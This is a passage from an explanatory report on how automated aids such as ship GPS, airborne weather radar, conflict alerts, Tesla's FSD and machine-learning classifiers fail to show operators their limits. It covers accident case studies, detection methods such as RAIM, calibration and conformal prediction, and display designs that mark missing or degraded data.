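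Most of the recommendations concerned design. The NTSB asked Raytheon to fit alarms that sound until someone silences them, and asked STN Atlas to have its system compare positions from independent receivers. It wanted the industry's data standards to include an explicit code for dead-reckoned positions. It also urged a formal analysis of how each part of a bridge system could fail, and thought such an analysis would probably have exposed the weaknesses in this one.

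In tests after the accident, the receiver switched to dead reckoning within two or three seconds of losing the antenna connection. The equipment had therefore detected the fault almost immediately, and the only difficulty was getting that information to the people at the console.

### Southern Airways Flight 242 and the storm behind the rain

On 4 April 1977, a Southern Airways DC-9 flying from Huntsville, Alabama, to Atlanta entered a severe thunderstorm over Georgia. Both engines failed after taking in huge amounts of water and hail, and the crew tried to land on a highway. Seventy-two people died, including nine on the ground.

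A weather radar sends out pulses of radio waves and measures how much energy raindrops reflect. Rain also absorbs and scatters some of the energy, which engineers call attenuation. If a band of rain lets half of the energy through in each direction, the echo from a storm behind it is only a quarter as strong as it would be in clear air. The storm then looks weaker than it is, or does not appear at all. Airborne radars like the DC-9's use a short wavelength, which rain attenuates more than longer ones. The effect may be particularly strong when rain covers the radome, the dome that protects the antenna.

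The display could make a weakened echo especially confusing. Radars of this type could blank out the strongest echoes, so the core of a storm appeared as a dark hole, or "contour", inside a bright ring. A dark patch could therefore mean either the heaviest rain or no rain. The pilot had to tell them apart by the pattern around the patch, which attenuation could distort.

The cockpit recording captured the crew trying to read the radar screen. "Looks heavy, nothing's going through that," the captain said as the aircraft approached the storm. The first officer asked whether one patch was a hole, and the captain replied that the radar was not showing one. Within a few minutes the captain decided the way was clear to the left, and the aircraft turned into the most intense part of the storm.

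The NTSB thought, in its 1978 report on the crash, that the radar should clearly have shown a contour at this distance. But the aircraft was already in rain, and attenuation might have distorted the picture so much that the captain took the core of the storm for a gap. This remains a possibility because the investigators could not recover what was on the screen. Testimony from another Southern Airways first officer, who had sat in the same cockpit on a flight into Huntsville that afternoon, supports it. The aircraft met hail and moderate to heavy rain on that flight, but the radar showed no contour, even though it seemed to be working properly.

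Attenuation was a known, fixed limit of the equipment, but the crew may not have known much about it. The NTSB found little about it in the manuals from Bendix, the radar's manufacturer, though one passage warned that severe rain close to the antenna reduced the radar's range and that ice on the radome could make all targets disappear. Nothing on the screen showed a pilot when either was happening.

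The crew also lacked information that would have made them less dependent on the radar. At least 20 minutes before take-off, the National Weather Service had identified very strong storms on the route, with signs of hail and cloud tops above 40,000 feet. Neither the airline's dispatchers nor air traffic control passed this on, and the pilots did not ask for it. They had flown the same route about two hours earlier and probably relied on what they had seen then. The NTSB considered fatigue but did not have enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

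The controllers' screens also had limits, because their designers had played down weather echoes to keep them from obscuring aircraft. Soon after take-off, the Huntsville controller told the crew that his equipment was filtering out the rain they were flying through. He explained this limit clearly, but his explanation concerned an earlier patch of weather and could not help the crew with the storm they flew into later.

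The Board's majority named the loss of both engines as the probable cause, and listed the captain's reliance on the radar as a contributing factor alongside the failures to pass on weather information. One member, Francis McAdams, dissented. He thought the probable cause was the captain's decision to enter the storm, and that the captain had prepared badly by not seeking more information.

The NTSB recommended research into how rain and ice weaken airborne radar, and asked the FAA to publish the results to pilots. It also wanted controllers to have a real-time display of rain or turbulence, and a common scale for describing storms. It advised against using airborne radar to find a way through storms rather than to stay clear of them.

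### The age of cockpit weather images

Many pilots can now view ground radar images in the cockpit. These images show a wider area than the aircraft's own radar, but they take time to arrive. In a 2012 safety alert, *In-Cockpit NEXRAD Mosaic Imagery*, the NTSB warned that the weather they show is always older than the age on the display.

The discrepancy comes from how providers make the images. Each ground radar needs several minutes to scan the sky. A provider then combines scans from many radars into one picture, a mosaic, and transmits it to aircraft. The displayed age is the time since the provider created the mosaic, not since the radars observed the rain. A pilot may therefore see "1 min" beside much older radar data. According to the alert, the oldest data could in extreme cases be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicated.

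A storm moving at 40 knots travels ten nautical miles in 15 minutes and more than 13 in 20, far enough to close a gap that still looks open on the screen. The alert described two fatal accidents in which the pilots had such images available, one in a helicopter in Tennessee in 2010 and the other in a light aircraft in Texas in 2011. As with Flight 242, it is hard to separate a pilot's use of an image from the decision to fly near bad weather.

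The NTSB advised pilots to remember that the image shows where the weather was, and to keep getting a full briefing before flight. But the time label is itself an indication of the image's limits, and it is misleading. A pilot who checks it, as a careful user should, may be more confident in old data than a pilot who had no label.

### A control room under maintenance at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was controlling both aircraft from its centre in Zurich, where its engineers were working on the radar system that night.

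The Zurich centre had a short-term conflict alert, which warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. Arab News quoted a Skyguide spokesman as saying that the alert was in "fallback mode" during the maintenance. In this mode, the visual warning did not appear on the controller's screen. The German investigators found that the controller did not know it was missing, because the notices about the work had not explained how it would affect his equipment. A screen without a warning would have looked the same to him as when there was no conflict. An audible alert still worked and sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

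The controller was also working alone, because his colleague had gone to rest, and he was handling a late arrival on a second screen. The maintenance had affected the telephones too, so a controller in Karlsruhe, whose own conflict alert had gone off, tried repeatedly to call Zurich and could not get through.

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, described the last minute of the flights in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). When the Zurich controller noticed the two aircraft were too close, he instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend. Both aircraft carried TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby traffic and advises pilots to climb or descend. It advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

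The controller's screen did not show TCAS advisories, so he depended on the pilots to report them. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after their first advisory and 13 seconds before the collision. Until then, he had no direct indication that his instruction conflicted with the advice in either cockpit.

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller had not noticed in time that the aircraft were too close, and the Tupolev's crew had descended although TCAS advised them to climb. The deeper causes it listed included incomplete and partly contradictory rules about TCAS, and Skyguide's failure to keep every open workstation staffed at night. Skyguide's managers had for years tolerated one controller working while the other rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the company accepted that it had not run its controller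 training and safety management properly.

Neither list includes the reduced conflict alert. It may well have contributed to the first cause, since the visual warning was meant to draw a controller's attention to such conflicts. But the accident is weaker evidence about unmarked limits than accounts of it often suggest. A lone controller with two screens might have missed a visual warning too, and the collision would probably not have happened if the Tupolev's crew had climbed.

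The BFU recommended a clear rule that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction contradicts it. It also recommended that maintenance procedures state how the work would affect operations and which backups would remain. The missing warning should have been among the easiest limits to show. Skyguide had scheduled the work, so no software had to detect the loss, and a note on the screen or a proper briefing would have been enough to inform the controller.

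### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is still investigating the most recent case, so the defect is alleged but not confirmed. The case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise and be ready to take over. FSD relies on cameras to detect the road and other traffic.

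NHTSA began the investigation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead the agency to seek a recall. The analysis covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles, up from an estimated 2.4 million in the first stage.

FSD is supposed to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. It allegedly fails to do so properly in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the agency's investigation, states that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle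 ahead or never detected it.

A late alert may be of little use at driving speed. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 metres every second, so a driver warned two seconds before a collision has about 60 metres to look up, understand the problem and brake.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, NHTSA writes that the drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to step in. NHTSA infers this from the reported circumstances of the crashes. Some of the drivers may instead have noticed the fog or glare and assumed that the cameras would still work well enough.

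In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how long FSD takes to detect an obstruction after it appears, then to alert the driver, and then to hand over control. It also asks which visibility problems the system cannot recognise at all. Finally, it asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers.

Tesla has been changing the detection function as well as the alert. It developed the function when it began dropping radar in 2021, and started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is some evidence that better detection can help, but the update apparently would not have changed the other six crashes.

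How closely the drivers supervised the system and what they believed about it may also have contributed. NHTSA quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they imply more capability than FSD has. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. However, Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The letter does not establish which of these statements, if any, the nine drivers had seen.

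Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Bloomberg News when the investigation moved to its second stage, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). During an earnings call in April 2025, the company had said that a new way of processing the camera signal, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had introduced this or which cars had it. NHTSA's July letter gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. In it, the agency asks whether Tesla intends to recall cars over its changes to the system, but does not order a recall or conclude that a defect exists.

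### Hindsight, joint causes and uneventful trips

Lützhöft and Dekker argue that knowing the Royal Majesty ran aground distorts the official account, because every report from the lookouts then looks like a warning. They suggest that to the second officer, the missing buoy was the first anomaly of the watch and a small one, since radar does sometimes fail to pick up a buoy. They also distinguish information that was available from information that was observable. The letters DR were on the screen for the whole voyage, but an officer who went to the chart table for a position would read it and leave without noticing them.

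Lützhöft and Dekker propose that, for the second officer, reporting the buoy may have amounted to reporting that the ship had reached the buoy's position. This helps correct the idea that the officers simply did not try, but it does not excuse everything. The master had asked whether the second officer had seen the buoy, and an honest answer would have given the master a reason to investigate.

Accidents also have several causes, which Lützhöft and Dekker describe as "all necessary and only jointly sufficient". On the Royal Majesty, a connected external alarm, a comparison with the Loran-C or the right depth setting might each have prevented the grounding. We therefore cannot tell from the accident how much the small letters on the screen contributed. We also cannot tell how well a better display would have worked, because the officers might have missed or misread that too.

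Investigators usually begin with an accident, so their reports leave out trips on which an aid passed a limit without showing it but the operator noticed in time or no harm followed. The Royal Majesty's receiver had switched to dead reckoning many times without consequence. No one knows how many other ships sailed for hours on estimated positions and reached port. The reports may also leave out accidents in which investigators never discovered that an aid had passed a limit.

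The nine Tesla crashes have the same problem, because the number of miles FSD drove in poor visibility over the period is uncertain. Nine crashes in a million miles would be a hundred times the rate of nine in a hundred million. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, including manual driving. That will help, but the agency did not ask for a breakdown by visibility in the letter's mileage question. To find out whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in fog, it would need to know how many miles each drove in fog, including trips on which nothing happened.

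## How can an automated system detect that it has reached a limit?

A system can show users that it has reached a limit only after it has detected that limit. The Royal Majesty's receiver detected its own problem, but other systems detect problems too late or not at all, as NHTSA alleges of Tesla's driving software. Detection methods range from simple electrical tests to statistical checks on learned models, which are programs that derive their rules from examples.

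### Self-tests

In a self-test, a device checks its own parts. For example, an ultrasonic parking sensor can send out a pulse and measure how its membrane vibrates afterwards, because a damaged or ice-covered membrane vibrates differently from a clean one. Software can also reject impossible readings, such as an outside temperature of 300 degrees, and readings that stay exactly constant when they should fluctuate a little.

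These tests find faults and some degraded states, but a device can pass all of them and still be at a limit. For example, a parking sensor with a perfect membrane still gets no echo from a thin post. To find an error in a device that is working normally, the system needs a second source of information about what the device measures.

### Comparing sources in satellite navigation

Aircraft GPS receivers make such a comparison through receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. The receiver works out its distance from each satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. Its own clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance:

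measured distance = true distance + (clock error × speed of light)

The receiver needs four satellites to solve for its three position coordinates and the clock error. With exactly four, it can usually find a solution even if one satellite is sending bad data, but the position will be wrong and the receiver can't detect the error from the calculation.

A fifth satellite gives the receiver one more measurement than it needs to calculate its position. If one of the five is badly wrong, usually no position will fit them all closely, so the receiver can detect the error. It still can't identify the bad satellite, because any four measurements will fit some position. With six satellites, it can leave out each in turn and test the other five, and only the group without the bad satellite will be consistent. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the same minimum numbers,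 but notes that the check also depends on where the satellites are relative to the user.

According to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of its guidance for pilots, ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad satellite signal, whereas receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) gives the pilot immediate feedback. A barometric altimeter, which measures height from air pressure, can replace one of the satellites RAIM needs. The allowed error shrinks during a flight, from five nautical miles en route to one near the airport, and again for the final approach, so an error that was acceptable over the ocean can set off an alert near the runway.

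RAIM generally produces two kinds of message. One means that the measurements disagree, so the position may be wrong. The other means that too few satellites are in view for the check to work, so the position may be right but the receiver cannot confirm it. The second message shows a limit unusually clearly because it distinguishes "no error found" from "unable to look for errors", which the rain map's blank patches do not. Hand-held receivers and those built only for flying in good visibility have no RAIM alerts, and the FAA cautions that they can show a wrong position without warning.

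### When the monitor shares the fault

RAIM depends on most of the satellite signals being good. Spoofers break that assumption by broadcasting counterfeit signals that lead the receiver to compute a false position. If the counterfeits agree with one another, the false position fits all of them and the check passes. In a presentation, the FAA (2015) described RAIM as only partially effective and warned that spoofing could put an "unflagged, erroneous position" on the main flight displays.

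Spoofing, which feeds a GPS receiver false signals, is harder to notice when it captures the receiver completely. *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a note from the aircraft receiver maker Garmin, explains that partial capture has much the same effects as jamming, which drowns out the real signals. Full capture that goes undetected can produce misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, considers spoofing the greater safety risk for this reason. Crews usually notice jamming at once, but no specific alert tells them which kind of interference they are facing.

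Hidden failures, such as those caused by spoofing, are harder to count than signal losses. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, reports that GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Aircraft record these losses automatically, but IATA was still developing an equivalent measure for spoofing.

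A false position can also corrupt safety systems. The terrain warning system, for example, uses the aircraft's satellite position to look ahead for high ground. IATA lists both false and missing "pull up" calls among the possible effects, and EASA reports that some false calls led crews to climb rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control. A workgroup paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, warns that a receiver may appear normal after spoofing ends while it still holds false data.

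A monitor is much more useful if its failures are independent of the aid's. If an aid misses one hazard in 100 and an independent monitor misses one in 100 of the aid's errors, both fail about once in 10,000 hazards. If the same bad inputs cause both to fail, they fail together once in 100 hazards, and the monitor adds nothing. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty failed this way because it shared its inputs with the receiver it was checking. A car that relies only on cameras has a similar problem in fog, because it must judge from a degraded image whether the image is good enough.

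A monitor with a different source of information avoids this. EASA advises crews to check their position against ground-based radio beacons and satellite time against other clocks, and tells airlines to ensure their backups do not rely on satellites. The FAA requires airlines flying over land or near the coast to carry a second navigation system independent of GPS. More than 50 nautical miles from shore, however, it lets two GPS-based systems count as independent because it considers the risk of interference there low. A second GPS receiver helps if the first one breaks, but not if both receive the same false signals.

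### Checking the age of data

Data that were correct when they arrived can become wrong even if nothing in the system fails. A data-age check marks data, or stops using them, when the time since the observation exceeds a set maximum. The maximum depends on how quickly the measured conditions change. A traffic speed may be useless after ten minutes, while an aircraft's navigation database stays valid until a printed expiry date, which the FAA tells pilots to check before a flight.

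The age of a measurement can also indicate how large an error might have become. Inertial navigation systems, which track an aircraft's movements from a known starting point, become less accurate over time, an effect engineers call drift. Dead reckoning has the same weakness. On the Royal Majesty, a display could have drawn a widening circle around the ship's estimated position using only a clock and a cautious estimate of the current.

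An age check works only if the time stamp gives the time of the observation. The cockpit weather images described earlier carried the time the provider assembled them, so they could pass an age check while containing much older radar scans. The system's clock must also be right. EASA warns that spoofing can corrupt an aircraft's clock and that one effect is discarded text messages from air traffic control, presumably because valid messages then appear to have the wrong time.

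### Checking the operational design domain

Driving systems can also check whether current conditions are within their operational design domain. A simple monitor might allow automated driving only on a motorway, in daylight, below a certain speed and with no more than light rain. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) explains that if one of these conditions fails, a human driver has to take over or the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes systems that act earlier, identifying an approaching limit and reducing what the vehicle does before its normal performance becomes unsafe.

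Missing a boundary may have no immediate effect. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that has left its operational design domain undetected and can still drive, but can no longer make its emergency stop. The passengers would notice nothing until a fault occurred, and whether the vehicle then stopped safely could depend on chance.

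Some conditions are easy to test. A map gives the road type and a clock gives the time of day. Visibility is harder, because fog varies over short distances and obscures a pale car more than a dark lorry. Conditions also combine, so a system that copes with drizzle and dusk separately may still fail in drizzle at dusk. If engineers divide five conditions into four levels each, they get 1,024 combinations.

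Limits are harder to specify for learned models. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use such models because they cannot fully specify the conditions in which the system will operate. The conditions they can write down, such as "daylight", may also differ from those that affect the model's performance, such as image contrast. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the design domain from the part of it that the model covers adequately. A car can therefore satisfy every rule of its design domain and still meet something too rare in the training data for the model to handle.

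Engineers could train a second model to recognise the boundary, but they would then need to know the conditions in which that model works. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves out neural-network detectors because each would need its own design domain.

Even a well-defined boundary can cause trouble if conditions hover around it. A monitor that switches automation off when visibility drops below 150 metres could switch it off and on repeatedly in patchy fog. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching off and on, such as off below 150 metres and on again only above 200. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) also suggests designing the system to work somewhat beyond its expected conditions, as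 a safety margin. It suggests notifying the operator at the edge of the design domain too, but accepts that the edge may be difficult to detect and describes validating design domains as an open research question.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Most machine-learning classifiers produce a score for each possible answer, and software can turn the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The highest percentage is the model's confidence in its answer. It is useful for detecting a limit only if it matches how often the model is right.

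A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

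ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right. It gives another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 70% of those right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 percentage points.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is right in the conditions the operator faces. For example, a model that always gives 90% confidence might be right 94% of the time in clear weather and 54% of the time in fog. If one case in ten occurs in fog, its overall accuracy is 90% and its ECE is zero, yet its confidence in fog is far too high.

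Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them on images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Detection accuracy fell by up to 62.9%, with the largest drop at night. The three detectors from the YOLO family had the best-calibrated confidence. The adverse-weather images came from a different collection than the clear ones, so different cameras and streets may account for some of the decline.

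An object detector can also be well calibrated and still miss many pedestrians. It assigns confidence scores only to the objects it reports, so the pedestrians it misses do not count toward the ECE.

### Withholding doubtful answers

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise withholds the answer or refers the case to a person. Researchers judge such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its selective error rate, which is the share of those answers that are wrong.

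Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If a threshold withholds 200 answers, 70 of them wrong, the system still gives 800 answers, 30 of them wrong, and withholds 130 that were correct.

| | Answered | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 770 | 130 | 900 |
| Wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model answers 800 of the 1,000 cases, a coverage of 80%, and the error rate among answered cases falls from 10% to 30 ÷ 800, or 3.75%. Withholding 200 answers at random would have removed only about 20 errors instead of 70 and left the rate at about 10%, so the confidence scores are clearly useful. But someone has to deal with the 200 withheld cases, including 130 that the model had right. The operator also still receives 30 wrong answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the 770 correct ones.

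A higher threshold would catch more of the 30 but also withhold more correct answers. To catch an error that the model makes with its highest confidence, it would have to withhold almost every answer. The threshold's reliability also depends on the cases that engineers used to choose it. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a procedure that guarantees, with high probability, a chosen accuracy among the answered cases. On microscope images of tissue, the procedure could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 test images than with 1,000, but a hospital may not have 10,000 labelled images of a rare disease.

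### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores are least trustworthy when the input is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on ten surgical instruments has to divide 100% of its confidence among those ten, so it may label an eleventh as one of them with high confidence.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme example. A classifier trained on video of human gallbladder operations had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled a familiar image a "grasper". It had never seen images of robotic instruments operating on pigs, but when it gave them the same label, its average confidence was 94%. A system that withheld only low-confidence answers would still have shown users many of these errors.

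Other methods measure how unusual the input is. One approach calculates how far the network's internal values for an image lie from those for the training images. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans, using 14 datasets. They scored each method by how often it rated a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. On unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, the standard confidence score averaged 53%. ViM, which combines internal distances with the classifier's scores, averaged 81%.

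The top method averaged 96%, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. The method uses the early stages of the network, which respond to edges and colours, so it detects a change of scanner or staining technique well. It did much worse on slides from the same scanner and institution that showed a different type of cell. A hospital might therefore get many alerts after buying a new scanner but few when slides showed a disease the model had never seen. The researchers also tuned the methods using examples of unfamiliar images, and a hospital cannot collect examples of every kind in advance.

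A detector of unfamiliar inputs also needs to distinguish changes that matter from those that do not. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied two standard tests for changed data to several prediction tasks, using tabular data from the COVID-19 period. Both tests detected a change in every task but could not distinguish the tasks where the model's guarantees had collapsed from those where they still held.

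### Conformal prediction

The guarantees in that study came from conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. A simple version starts with several hundred cases that have known answers and were not used to train the model. Engineers record the score the model gave the correct answer in each case, then find the cut-off that 90% of these scores reach, with a small correction for the number of cases. For a new case, the system lists every answer that scores at or above the cut-off. A skin-lesion classifier might list only "mole" for an easy image and "mole, melanoma" for a harder one.

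If *C*(*X*) is the set for a case *X*, *Y* is the correct answer and α is the accepted error rate, the method guarantees that

P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however poor the model is, because a poor model produces longer lists. It requires new cases to come from the same mix as the test cases, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. "Coverage" here means how often the list contains the correct answer, which differs from its meaning in selective prediction.

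Mehrtens and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. The guarantee held on new images from those clinics but failed on images from two others. It also failed when they changed the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue, as might happen at a hospital with sicker patients. Resetting the cut-off with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but each new site would need its own labelled images.

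The guarantee also holds only on average. In the same study, sets for skin images contained the correct answer often enough overall, but more often than required for harmless moles and less often than required for melanoma. A system can also meet the guarantee with useless output. If the only possible answers were benign and malignant, it could list both for 90% of patients and give a single wrong answer for the other 10%. It would meet a 90% target but be wrong every time it gave only one answer.

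Larger failures have occurred in medical prediction outside imaging. In the COVID-19 study, sets that should have contained the correct answer 90% of the time did so between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) found that coverage for models of kidney disease fell from as high as 97% to between 22% and 25% on patients from a different database. Some of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, which would have looked like certainty to a doctor. The paper suggests that operators treat a fall in coverage as an immediate signal that a model is outside its valid domain. But operators can calculate coverage only once they know the true diagnoses, so it would often work better as a later audit than as a live warning.

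Some methods are meant to restore coverage without new labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses in place of the missing labels. This reduced the loss of coverage on standard sets of small images, but the lists of possible labels became longer on average.

In driving, the equivalent drawback is false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used a related method to set a detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On another collection of images, using a single threshold for all weather meant missing 25% of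 objects in fog, while separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept misses below 20%, with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. But to use separate thresholds, the car has to identify the weather, and the paper's camera-only weather estimators could not isolate fog.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose choosing the trade-off directly. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a designer would accept to avoid one missed object, and *p* the probability that a detection is real. Dropping the detection has an expected loss of λ*p*, and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the software should keep it when *p* is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ). A designer who would accept nine false alarms per avoided miss would keep anything with at least a 10% chance of being real. This rule doesn't require information about the weather, but it estimates *p* from the detector's own outputs, and it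 can't recover an object that the detector did not register, whatever the value of λ.

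## Which interface designs make limits visible?

An aid that detects a limit still has to show it in a form the operator can read quickly. The best form depends on what the operator needs to know. A pilot looking at an empty patch of screen needs to know whether the system had any data for that area, while a driver using cruise control may need to know how much harder the car can brake.

### "Nothing found" or "no data"

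The simplest design gives missing data its own colour. The terrain warning systems on many aircraft rely on a database of ground heights. Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011) describes a display that colours the ground green, yellow or red according to its height relative to the aircraft. Areas with no heights in the database appear in magenta and areas with no significant terrain appear in black, so pilots can tell the two apart.

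The basic version of this terrain display leaves out ground more than 2,000 feet below the aircraft, so it is entirely black when the aircraft is high above a mountain range. An optional version called Peaks adds green bands for lower ground and prints the highest and lowest elevations in view. These elevations are useful even when the ground is no threat, because they show that the system has data for the area.

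Garmin's *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System* describes a display that shows no terrain outside the area its database covers. Terrain alerts are also unavailable within one degree of latitude of either pole. A pilot who knows the database's limits can interpret a blank area correctly, but a blank area needs more explanation than a coloured one.

Weather radar needs to show where rain has weakened its beam. This weakening, called attenuation, may have misled the crew of Flight 242. *Optimum Use of the Weather Radar* (2018) warns that crews may mistake the shadowed area behind heavy rain, which appears green or black, for one with little or no threat. Some of Honeywell's older radars for business and private aircraft mark this area in cyan. Stephen Hammack, a pilot who works for Honeywell, explains in *Weather Radar Modes* that the feature calculates the distance at which the beam becomes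 too weak to go further and colors everything beyond it. He advises never flying into these areas, since the pilot has no idea what is in them.

The MultiScan radar on the Boeing 737 MAX uses a less conspicuous mark. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, a yellow arc appears at the outer edge of the display when rain has created an attenuated area. The US Army's *Operator and Crewmember Checklist C-12V Aircraft* explains that areas beyond such an arc may contain rain the display does not show. The arc gives the direction of the attenuated area but does not cover it, so the area may still look clear.

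On the 737 MAX, the arc itself works only when the radar is at its calibrated sensitivity and the aircraft is within 80 nautical miles of a thunderstorm. At other sensitivity settings, a missing arc is not evidence that the radar can penetrate the rain. RTX, which makes MultiScan radars, lists the alert as a feature of its RTA-4100 model, but SAE International's *Convective Weather Displays and Indicators* notes that some automated radars do not show attenuation.

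Colours can also mean different things on the same screen. Honeywell's terrain picture can appear on a weather radar display, where a label or nearby indicator shows that terrain is selected. Magenta marks the strongest echoes on the radar but missing data on the terrain picture. Cyan marks an unknown area on some of Honeywell's radars, but on the Peaks terrain display it marks water at sea level, a known feature. A pilot who overlooks the label or indicator could take an unknown area for a known one.

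Electronic sea charts show where surveys are missing and how good the existing ones are. The chart supplier NAVTOR says grey areas are unsurveyed and advises customers to use paper charts there. In surveyed areas, navigators can see a rating of the survey's quality, drawn as groups of stars.

| Symbol | Rating | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Six stars | A1 | The survey found all significant features on the seabed, with very high accuracy |
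| Five stars | A2 | The survey found all significant features, with high accuracy |
| Four stars | B | Uncharted dangers are unlikely but possible |
| Three stars | C | Some depths may differ from the chart |
| Two stars | D | Some depths may differ greatly from the chart |
| The letter U | U | Nobody has yet assessed the quality |

In its *Guidelines and Recommendations for HOs for the Allocations of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2025), the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets standards for sea charts, tells national chart-makers how to assign data-quality ratings. Even a low rating is useful information. In the IHO's *New guide on accuracy of depth information in Electronic Navigational Charts*, Rogier Broekman of the Dutch navy's hydrographic service says that good data quality "means that the end-user is well informed" about how good the data are.

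A chart can also contain an object without enough detail to draw it properly. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, explains that a question mark then replaces the usual symbol. In one of its examples, the chart-maker did not know the shape of some beacons and left the field blank. The latest version of the symbol software would have drawn question marks, but a small error in earlier versions prevented this. Old software can therefore fail to show a limit even when the chart data are correct.

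The chart treats isolated dangers, such as wrecks and rocks, more cautiously. It marks those of unknown depth with the same symbol as those shallower than the navigator's chosen safe depth. The navigator cannot tell the two apart, but a wrong guess will probably lead only to a detour, whereas on a display where unknown areas look empty, it can lead the ship into the danger.

### Showing the age and source of data

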